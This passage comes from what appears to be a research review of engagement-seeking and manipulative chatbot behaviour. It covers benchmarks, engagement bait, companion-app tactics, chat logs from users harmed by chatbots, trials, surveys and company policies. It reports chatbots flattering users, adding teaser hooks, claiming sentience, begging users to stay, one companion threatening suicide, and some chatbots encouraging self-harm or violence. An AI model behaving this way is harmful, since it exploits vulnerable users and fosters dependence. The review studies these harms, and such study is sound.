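*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts intended to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour. The researchers wrote some of the prompts themselves, had language models write more in the same style, and reviewed the results. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) judged the replies.

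One of DarkBench's six categories is "user retention", which it defines as trying to create a sense of friendship, particularly by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. This appeared in 77% of replies on average, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. In one example, a user calls the chatbot friendly and asks whether it could talk every day, and a delighted yes counts as a violation. Such a reply might encourage dependence, but it isn't an attempt to stop the user from leaving. The prompts were designed to provoke these replies, so the 77% average is a poor guide to how often they occur in ordinary conversations. All 14 models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

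*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark built from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. It covers nine behaviours, including flattery, claiming human experiences and *engagement hooks*, which are tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependence beyond what the user asked for. The researchers used a series of language models to find opening messages that had drawn these behaviours from ChatGPT, and had other models rewrite related messages to make such behaviour more likely. The benchmark contains 322 real messages and 647 rewritten ones.

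Three older models then answered every message. If any of them showed one of the nine behaviours, that behaviour became a check for that message. This produced 3,147 checks across the 969 messages. The scores therefore measure how often a model fails where at least one of the older models failed, not how often it fails in everyday use.

A second test, which the researchers have kept private, uses 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean but a later one wasn't. The newest models in the study, all released in September 2026, had these failure rates over all nine behaviours:

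| Model | First reply | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |

Grok 3 failed 67.3% of the checks on first replies, and Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, failed fewer, so developers can reduce these behaviours quickly. Developers could have trained the September models on the opening messages, which had been public since May, but the models ranked in the same order on the private test.

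Grok 4.7 also had the lowest rate of engagement hooks, more than 50 points below the worst model. Claude Opus 4.6 used hooks in about 36% of the relevant checks, and giving it more time to reason barely changed this. The researchers also looked for behaviour that ChatGPT showed only after a clean first reply, which a benchmark that stops after one reply would miss. Hooks accounted for 126 of the 273 cases they confirmed, more than any other behaviour.

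### Who judges the hook?

Automated judges' verdicts differ more on hooks than on most other behaviours. In EUDAIMONIA, the main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged violations in 49% of the replies checked for hooks, while GPT-5.4 flagged 79% of the same replies.

A measure called *Cohen's kappa* shows how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is how often they agree and c is how often they would agree if each made its judgements at random but at its usual rate. Here c is 0.49 × 0.79 + 0.51 × 0.21, or about 0.5. The two judges had a kappa of 0.39, so they gave the same verdict on roughly 70% of replies, when chance alone would have produced 50%.

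On a sample of 20 replies, pairs of human annotators agreed about hooks 95% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 57.5%. The sample is small, but it suggests that the concept is clear enough for people and that the automated judges apply it differently. Still, all three judges that Huang, Zhu and colleagues tried ranked the models in nearly the same order overall, so the rankings are more trustworthy than any single percentage for hooks.

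The verdict on hooks also changed in 14 of 36 comparisons when the researchers rephrased messages without changing their meaning.

*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) tested how well manipulation by chatbots can be detected. Language models generated conversations in which a chatbot was told to manipulate, persuade or simply help a simulated user, and people labelled the conversations for manipulation. The labellers found it in about 84% of the conversations in which the chatbot was told to manipulate. Chatbots told only to persuade also often manipulated the user, including by gaslighting and playing on fear. A small classifier trained on these labels detected manipulation about as well as the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but neither was reliable enough to monitor real products.

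Detection is harder when manipulation is rare. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of innocent replies. Out of 1,000 replies, it would correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag 98, so only about one flag in seven would be right. A company could still use the detector to compare two versions of a chatbot, but people would need to check individual cases.

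### "Would you like me to…?"

General assistants often end a reply by offering to do more. After giving a recipe, for example, an assistant might offer to write a shopping list. *Continuation prompt strategy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes this as an attempt to anticipate what people need and reports that it became noticeable in early 2025. Many users don't know what a chatbot can do, so an offer can save them from thinking of the next request.

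Other users find the habit tiresome. *ChatGPT's Communication Patterns Have Become Problematic*, also on the forum, complains that every reply ends with a question about the user's preferences, which makes a conversation feel like a customer service call. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* gives more extreme examples, such as an offer to reveal "the one life changing hack you might have missed". It interprets these as attempts to increase engagement, because most people use ChatGPT only lightly and better retention would make it more attractive to advertisers. That motive is plausible, but it doesn't show how the habit arose.

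*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a blog post from March 2026, measured ordinary offers separately from bait. Eight models answered randomly selected general requests without a system prompt, and another model classified the 864 replies.

| Model | Replies | Offered extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16% |
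| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 71% |

The classifier flagged three replies as bait, but the post's author overruled it on all three, so none of the replies counted as bait. Some samples are small, and the 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 represents six replies. But the difference between GPT-5.3 Chat and GPT-5.4 mini is far too large to be chance, so models from the same company can differ greatly in how often they offer more work.

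A chatbot can introduce a useful offer and a teaser with the same words. When it says "If you want, I can turn this into a shopping list", the user knows what she will get and can easily decline. When it says "If you want, I can tell you the one mistake most cooks make", it withholds a fact that would have fitted into the reply. A reasonable test is whether the chatbot could have included the information without much burden on the reader. By that test, the mistake is a teaser, while the shopping list is a useful offer because many people wouldn't want it.

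Counting how often people accept offers won't separate teasers from useful offers, because a teaser gets people to say yes by making them curious. The experiments on farewells show how well this can work, though they tested a companion chatbot as users were leaving, not an assistant in the middle of a task. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) found that users tended to engage more after a model asked a question that showed curiosity, but the result varied between data sets and the comparison wasn't randomised. A better measure would be whether people who accept an offer think afterwards that the extra reply was worth reading.

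Developers can change these habits quickly. According to TechRound's *ChatGPT Has Been Flattering You and It Could Be Costing Your Business*, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 in mid-March 2026 to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing". OpenAI's examples included "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…", though the second could equally introduce a useful offer. On 16 March, the blog post's author could still get bait from ChatGPT by asking how to rake a yard, but on 17 March this no longer worked.

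### How users see these patterns

In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), Shi, Xiao and colleagues showed 34 people manipulative and neutral replies to the same situations. Participants often recognised manipulation from cues such as exaggerated agreement, biased framing or intrusive questions, but they sometimes saw the same behaviour as ordinary help. They also disagreed about whether to blame the company, the model or the user.

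People who saw these behaviours as ordinary help weren't necessarily fooled. A closing offer of more help is useful to someone who wants the next step, and some people enjoy a companion that says it will miss them. But someone who thinks the offer is meant to help might feel differently if they learned that the developers had kept it because it lengthened conversations.

Users often reacted strongly when the behaviour was blatant. Discussing the experiment with Jessie on Reddit afterwards, some participants called the chatbot clingy or possessive, and one compared it to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) heard similar accounts from 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. They described companions that coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One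 companion threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up.

The researchers recruited participants on social media and approached people who had posted publicly about their relationships, so such cases may be much rarer among users in general. But 13 of the 16 participants also shared excerpts from their chats, so the study doesn't rely only on their memories. It also covers long relationships, which an audit of four exchanges and a goodbye can't examine.

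### Where a tactic comes from

A tactic in a finished product has at least four possible origins. Training or selection on engagement may have favoured it. The model may have imitated people begging each other not to leave. The tactic may follow from a written persona, since a chatbot playing a jealous lover will probably act jealous. Or a designer may have asked for it. De Freitas and colleagues do not establish the origin of the farewell tactics.

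Differences between the apps don't settle why the tactics appear. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid them, but not that other companies added them deliberately. Chai, which had published an account of selecting replies to keep users typing, used the tactics least often of the five apps that used any. Its methods may have changed since 2023, but this result doesn't fit a simple link between more optimisation for engagement and more manipulative farewells. On the apps with many characters, the researchers chose popular ones. If users prefer clingy characters, or the app promotes those that hold people's attention, popular characters could be more likely to use the tactics even if the model wasn't trained to.

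Kran and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. A model might favour its developer because the company appears often in its training data. Rewards can also have unexpected effects, as when Meta's training on love reactions halved its assistant's follow-up questions.

Auditors can sometimes rule out a possible cause of a behaviour by removing part of the product. The yard-raking question produced bait on ChatGPT's website, but never in 450 runs without a system prompt. The blog post concludes that a changed system prompt probably caused the bait, partly because it seemed to appear in several models at once and later disappear from all of them. This is reasonable, though the website may not have run exactly the same models as the test, and the evidence for the timing comes from users' social media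 posts. Training could also have made the models unusually likely to produce bait when a prompt encouraged it. Even if the system prompt was responsible, the company could have chosen that prompt for its effect on engagement, as Slingshot AI did with Ash.

The case also exposes a weakness in most benchmarks. Auditors usually test models through a programming interface, which is cheap and easy to automate but leaves out the system prompt, memory and other features of the app. Such an audit would have missed the bait that users were complaining about. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title using standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, where one might expect the interface to matter less. Auditing the app itself takes longer but tests the version people use.

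Companies could find out much more. To test for imitation, they could send the same farewells to a version of the model from before any training on users' reactions. If that version produced pleas to stay just as often, later training didn't create the behaviour. They could also have their reward model score a neutral goodbye and a clingy one in the same conversation. A higher score for the clingy reply would show that the training favoured it. Internal documents and A/B test results could show whether anyone asked for the tactic, or noticed it and kept it because metrics improved.

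The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether engagement counts towards the reward, and to run each with and without the persona. Suppose the chatbot resisted 4% of goodbyes with neither the persona nor the engagement reward, 15% with the persona alone, 6% with the reward alone, and 37% with both (these figures are invented). The reward would add 2 percentage points without the persona but 22 with it, so most of the behaviour would appear only when the two were combined. Outside researchers could run this experiment on an open model, but only the company can run it on the model its users talk to.

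## Chat logs, trials and surveys: how users fare

A chatbot that keeps people talking exploits them only if the extra conversation does them little good, so researchers have to track how users fare as well as what the chatbot does. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) starts with cases that had gone badly wrong.

Researchers collected the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families did. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from chats with GPT-4o. About half the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as theories of faster-than-light travel. One participant, who believed that AI was sentient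 and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots do, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming to be sentient. They then had Gemini 3 Flash score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. On a sample of 560 messages, it matched the majority judgement of human annotators 78% of the time. Agreement varied a lot between codes, and was close to chance for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. By Gemini's scores, the chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21% of their messages.

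Moore and colleagues then tested which messages predict a longer conversation, using a regression of roughly this form:

log(messages remaining) = a + b · code + c · position.

Here, code is 1 if the message shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and position is how far through the conversation the message comes. The number of remaining messages is exp(b) times as large when the behaviour is present. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average, so b was above 0.69. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was over 50% longer.

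These figures don't show that romance kept anyone talking. Suppose half of all conversations last 20 messages and half last 200, because some people have more free time, and nobody mentions romance before the 50th message. Halfway through, the short conversations have 10 messages left and the long ones have 100. Every romantic message comes from a long conversation, so romance predicts more remaining messages without having any effect. Adjusting for a message's relative position doesn't fix this, because it compares the halfway point of a short conversation with that of a long one.

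Cause and effect could also run the other way, since someone who is already infatuated will both express it and keep typing. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these topics might cause overuse or result from it, but they go further in their conclusion, writing that relational themes "promoted" very long conversations. The sample can't settle the question because all 19 people had reported harm and the team excluded logs without signs of delusion, which left no group of unharmed users for comparison.

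The logs are better evidence of how chatbots respond to people in trouble. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them a third of the time.

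### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Randomised trials can show what effects a chatbot has, at least for the features that researchers assign at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They didn't assign anyone to heavy use or to go without a chatbot.

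People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. The engaging voice also made more small talk, and software flagged 14% of its messages for ignoring a user's discomfort or need for space, compared with 3% for text.

Yet people who used it didn't fare worse on the trial's main measures. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that these users were slightly less lonely than text users (a coefficient of −0.03, on a scale from 1 to 4) and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.11, on a scale from 1 to 5). Assigning people personal topics made them slightly lonelier than letting them choose freely (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06). These effects are tiny. Loneliness scores, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.77 across participants.

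Adjusting for time spent talking may also hide part of the effect. Suppose an engaging voice is pleasant company but makes people talk for longer, which makes them lonelier. Comparing people who talked for equally long would capture the benefit of the company but miss the harm from the extra time, which is part of what a study of engagement needs to test.

The trial's most worrying results concern heavy use, which the researchers observed but did not assign. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier (0.03), saw less of other people (−0.05) and became more dependent on it (0.10), even after the analysis adjusted for their starting levels. Heavy use may not have caused these changes, because a break-up, for example, could make someone both lonelier and keener to chat. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about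 people who talk to a companion for hours.

### One chatbot, made warmer or colder

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, changed the behaviour that people worry about most directly. They used a *steering vector*, which is a direction in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to some trait. While the model writes, the researchers change those numbers from h to

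h + λv,

where v is the direction for seeking a relationship and λ sets the strength. At λ = 1, their Llama model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and confided in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional and personal matters or government policy. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

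| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it between conversations | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
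| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because the warm versions lost some of their appeal and partly because people found the cold ones more engaging over time. Meanwhile, people became sadder at the end of conversations, especially with the warm versions and in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between *wanting* and *liking*, which researchers also study in addiction.

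This is the most direct evidence so far that a reward for engagement could favour a chatbot that does people no lasting good. The moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) was the most engaging, and people became most attached to it. A developer who chose among the five versions by users' ratings would therefore probably have picked the one that created the most attachment, with no measurable gain in health. If the developer had judged them after a month instead of a day, the warm versions would still have had an advantage, but a smaller one. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 already behaved like their Llama model at a strength of about 0.28.

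The study also found little evidence of harm. The margin of error for emotional health was 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, which rules out a large average effect from this much use. Participants felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version than a cold one, by 2.5 points, though this too faded. The one negative result was that people who discussed their emotions for a month had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a separate group who had only one conversation suggests that this was because discussing policy helped, not because discussing emotions hurt.

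### Relief from loneliness

Other studies find that companions help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person. (De Freitas also led the audit of how companions respond to goodbyes.) *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, particularly if they had few human connections, but those who had become emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether their AI use or their level of loneliness came first.

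In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot for three weeks or, in the control group, to play word games. According to De Freitas's (2026) summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the chatbot made no overall difference to participants' loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

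Talking to a chatbot can make someone feel better for an evening without changing how they feel a month later. Temporary relief is still worth something, but how much depends on what the person would otherwise have done with the time.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and blocked 36 AI websites in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also saw more people in person. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. Emotional state, general wellbeing and time spent working didn't change significantly.

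Around 84% of these participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and some said that when they went without it, they asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. A chatbot can therefore leave people lonelier just by being useful, without flattering them or trying to stop them from leaving. This harm would register as a success in engagement metrics, but it isn't manipulation, so loneliness among heavy users is weak evidence of exploitation.

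The effect is small and could be partly spurious. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who give something up for two weeks may expect to feel better. About 26% of the one-day group, who could earn a $5.71 bonus, dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who could earn $80. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the data to account for the dropouts, but reweighting can correct only for differences they had measured.

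### Confiding in a companion

Much of the worry about data-quality rewards is that a chatbot might get people to reveal more than is good for them. Confiding in other people is usually associated with closeness and wellbeing. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues examined whether the same is true of confiding in Character.AI's chatbots. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the app, 237 of whom also shared their chats.

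Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, though 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". Those who came mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than the rest. The link with disclosure also differed between the two groups. Leaving out the other variables, the fitted equation is

wellbeing = constant − 0.28 C + 0.08 D − 0.38 C · D,

where C is 1 for people who came mainly for companionship and 0 for everyone else, and D is how much a person disclosed, in standard deviations from the average. For most users, each extra standard deviation of disclosure went with wellbeing 0.08 higher. For those seeking companionship, it went with wellbeing 0.30 lower (0.08 − 0.38).

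Many people who confided in a companion presumably did so because they already felt terrible, so the pattern doesn't establish that confiding harms people who are looking for company. Among the chats in which users revealed a lot, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. The pattern also depends on how the researchers identified companionship. When they used people's descriptions of their chatbot instead of their stated main reason for using it, the difference in the effect of disclosure shrank to −0.11 and was no longer statistically significant.

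Reports of the study have overstated the danger to isolated people. In the paper's regressions, more intense use went with higher wellbeing, and the link was stronger for people with small social networks. The slope was about 0.36 for people one standard deviation below the average network size and 0.14 for people one standard deviation above it. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* says instead that intense use went with poor wellbeing among users with small networks. Those users did have lower wellbeing overall and were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but the link between companionship and lower wellbeing was about the same whatever the size of someone's network.

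### Do lonely people use more, or does use make people lonelier?

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to change first, which a single survey can't. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

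The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, though the two measures may capture different things. A passing feeling of isolation can change within weeks, while a person's circle of friends usually changes slowly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes the study as exploratory, and Dunn says only that chatbots can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness.

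In a second panel study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start predicted heavy use a year later, which went with less time spent with other people and lower wellbeing. Early heavy use didn't directly predict lower wellbeing. This panel has a similar limitation to the first, because the measures of later use, time with other people and wellbeing all came from the same survey. The order could therefore be the reverse. A person who has become depressed might see friends less and then spend more time with a chatbot.

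Both directions could operate at once and form a loop. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person who becomes one unit lonelier uses a chatbot 0.3 units more, and that each extra unit of use adds 0.1 units of loneliness. One trip round the loop adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 units, the next adds 0.03² and so on, for a total of

1 + 0.03 + 0.03² + … = 1/(1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.03.

The chatbot has made the original loneliness 3% worse, which hardly matters. For someone with links of 0.9 and 0.8, the total loneliness is 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6 times the original. A loop that is harmless for most people could therefore be serious for a few whose use responds strongly to how they feel and who have few other people to turn to.

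### Attachment and addiction

Some researchers call the serious cases addiction. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who escape into role-play, people who depend on a pretend companion, and people who can't stop pursuing questions. But in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept.

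Much of the disagreement is about measurement. There is no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction, and the review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* reports that many studies borrow their criteria from gambling, gaming or social media. Typical signs are constantly thinking about the activity, needing more and more of it, and feeling bad without it. A programmer who thinks about a chatbot all day, uses it more every month and is irritable during an outage shows all three signs, but might only be relying on it as a work tool, like a laptop. The criteria also need evidence of damage, such as lost sleep, neglected friends or failed attempts to stop.

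Attachment raises a similar problem. In psychology, the word means seeking out a particular figure for safety when distressed and using that figure as a secure base from which to face the world, which is more than fondness. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at the end of conversations, which people also feel at the end of a television series. They also let participants choose whether to say goodbye to their chatbot after the final session, which took a little extra time. The 44% who did had reported much more sadness, but the warm and cold versions didn't differ significantly on average. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on companions as a clinical disorder.

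People can spend more time on something than they want to without being ill, as in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. The lack of a recognised disorder therefore doesn't show that users are fine. Users can be exploited without being addicted, so whether their use counts as an addiction matters more for treatment than for judging a chatbot's training.

### Who is at risk, and what averages hide

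If a chatbot lowered the wellbeing of 4% of its users by a full standard deviation and raised that of 10% by 0.4 standard deviations, the average change would be zero. In an app with ten million users, 400,000 people would be much worse off, but a trial that reported only the average would show no effect. Kirk and colleagues' result for emotional health and the result of the word-game trial are both compatible with this pattern.

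Kirk and colleagues looked beyond the average and grouped participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting rose or fell over the month. They describe the 23% who came to like the chatbot less but felt sadder at parting as showing signs of dependency. About a quarter of people would have been in this group if both measures had changed at random, so the percentage alone isn't alarming.

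The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who talked to a warm version than among those who talked to a cold one, or one extra person in every 23. It was about 9 points more common among people who talked to a warm version and discussed their emotions than among those who did neither, or one extra person in every 11. Warmth combined with emotional discussion is probably the closest to how people use companion apps. The pattern is a statistical sign and not a clinical finding, and nobody yet knows how many of these people would have come to harm.

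Other studies suggest which traits might identify the most vulnerable users, though none assigned those traits at random. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended up lonelier, and those who had used companion apps before became more dependent on ChatGPT. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but their usual daily time on it made no difference. Hours of use may therefore be a poor guide to who is at risk, and a person's state of mind and reasons for using a chatbot might be better ones.

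Loneliness alone doesn't reliably predict whether a companion chatbot will help or harm someone. Lonely people have the most to gain from company, and *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and higher wellbeing was strongest among them. But they may also be harmed the most if the chatbot replaces the few people they still see. A rule that kept lonely people away from companions could therefore do harm as well as good.

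None of these trials could reliably detect very rare harms. If delusions like those in the chat logs affected one user in 10,000 over a month, a trial with 2,000 people would have an 82% chance of including no cases at all. The same rate among 500 million users would mean 50,000 cases. Researchers also monitor participants closely and would step in if someone were in danger, so using a chatbot in a trial is safer than using one alone at home. Researchers can find such cases by collecting logs from people who have been harmed, but this can't show how common they are. A chatbot that had learned to treat susceptible users differently, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, could harm those users while looking harmless in a trial of the general public.

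## Company statements, lawsuits and rules on engagement

Trials can measure how a chatbot affects its users but can't show which objective its developers were pursuing. Companies' statements give some evidence of that, and so may lawsuits and investigations, which can force companies to hand over internal documents.

### What companies say they are aiming for

In August 2025, three months after withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company wrote that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked", and that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left having done what they came for. It also pays attention to whether they return "daily, weekly, or monthly", which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and it hopes that people it helps will subscribe "for the long haul". On the same day, it began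 suggesting breaks during long sessions.

OpenAI made a firmer promise when it announced advertising in January 2026. One of the principles in its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) is "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Two months later, it published *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the public document that sets out how its models should behave. In it, the company says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

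The January promise rules out optimising for time spent altogether, while the March promise leaves room for time that benefits the user, and OpenAI would presumably decide which time that is. Neither rules out optimising for return visits. The Model Spec covers the model but not the rest of the product, so a notification that draws people back to the app could fall outside it. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach a model behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and it treats such conflicts as serious bugs. A chatbot could therefore have learned tactics for holding attention even if the company's promise about objectives is sincere.

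Anthropic addresses dependence more directly in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Askell and Carlsmith write there that Claude shouldn't foster excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. They accept reliance that people "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has asked to improve their own skills might regret depending on Claude. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about their having other sources. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return for the value it adds and not out of compulsion.

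This target for behaviour is better than a usage figure, but it is much harder to score, and it doesn't specify which usage figures a company should consider when choosing between versions. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the document, and Claude Opus 4.6 used engagement hooks in the EUDAIMONIA benchmark.

Meta has been more open about wanting engagement. In a report on training its AI characters, its engineers described the goals as engagement breadth and depth. Character.AI has mostly announced limits on use. In December 2024 it said it would notify users after an hour-long session, and in October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, limiting them to two hours a day in the meantime. Such limits can reduce the harm from a chatbot that is hard to leave, but they don't show whether the company was also training or selecting its characters to hold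 attention.

### Return visits in place of time spent

A company that says it measures whether people return, rather than how long they stay, has replaced one engagement metric with another. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on how often the company counts returns.

Suppose Priya uses a chatbot once in a 30-day month, for four minutes, to understand her lab results. Tom talks to it for 90 minutes every night and wishes he didn't. Measured by time, Tom counts 675 times as much as Priya (2,700 minutes against 4). Measured by days of use, he counts 30 times as much. If the company records only whether someone used the chatbot during the month, the two count equally. The longer the period, the less Tom's habit adds to the company's figure, but a monthly figure is also too coarse to show that he uses the chatbot more than he wants to.

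There are still good reasons to prefer return visits as a measure. Coming back is a new decision, and people usually make it after some time away from the conversation. By then, Priya may have learned from her doctor whether the explanation was right. A chatbot that spreads one answer over six messages increases the time she spends but gives her no further reason to return. One that falsely confirms a restaurant booking may lose a customer when she arrives to find no table. If a company counts return visits, its chatbot can also tell Tom to go to bed without hurting the company's figures, as long as he comes back the next day.

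OpenAI's view that people returning to a chatbot shows it is useful is more convincing for spreadsheet work than for companionship. People also return out of habit or loneliness, or because they like being flattered, as seems to have happened with the GPT-4o update. And some of the best help ends the need for more, as with Alberts's exercise app.

Its other measure, whether people did what they came for, comes closer to measuring benefit. But the company has to ask users or infer the answer from transcripts, and some users don't come with a definite purpose. Tom may well say he came for companionship and got it.

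### What subscriptions, usage fees and adverts pay for

The provider pays for the computing power behind every reply, so a long conversation is valuable to it only if the conversation brings in more money than it costs. The source of that money affects what a company would want its chatbot to learn.

| Source of income | What the provider gets paid for | Effect of an extra hour of conversation |
|---|---|---|
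| Flat subscription | People joining and renewing | A cost, unless it makes people more likely to renew |
| Usage fees | The amount of text processed | More income for the provider, a bigger bill for the customer |
| Advertising | Adverts that people see or click | More room for adverts, a gain only if they earn more than the replies cost |

With a flat subscription, the most profitable customer in any given month is one who pays and hardly uses the product. But a company can still profit from longer conversations if they make users more likely to renew. As an invented example, suppose a subscription costs $8 a month, each message costs the provider one cent, and a typical user sends 300 messages a month and has an 80% chance of renewing each month. The provider earns $5 a month for an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 months, or $25 in total. If a clingier chatbot gets the user to send 500 messages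 a month and raises the chance of renewal to 90%, the provider earns only $3 a month, but for an average of 10 months, or $30 in total.

If a companion app pays by the word to use another company's model, longer conversations earn the provider more but cost the app's owner more. Similarly, a university that pays for the AI interviewer by the minute has a financial reason to object to small talk, though its bill doesn't include the respondent's unpaid time.

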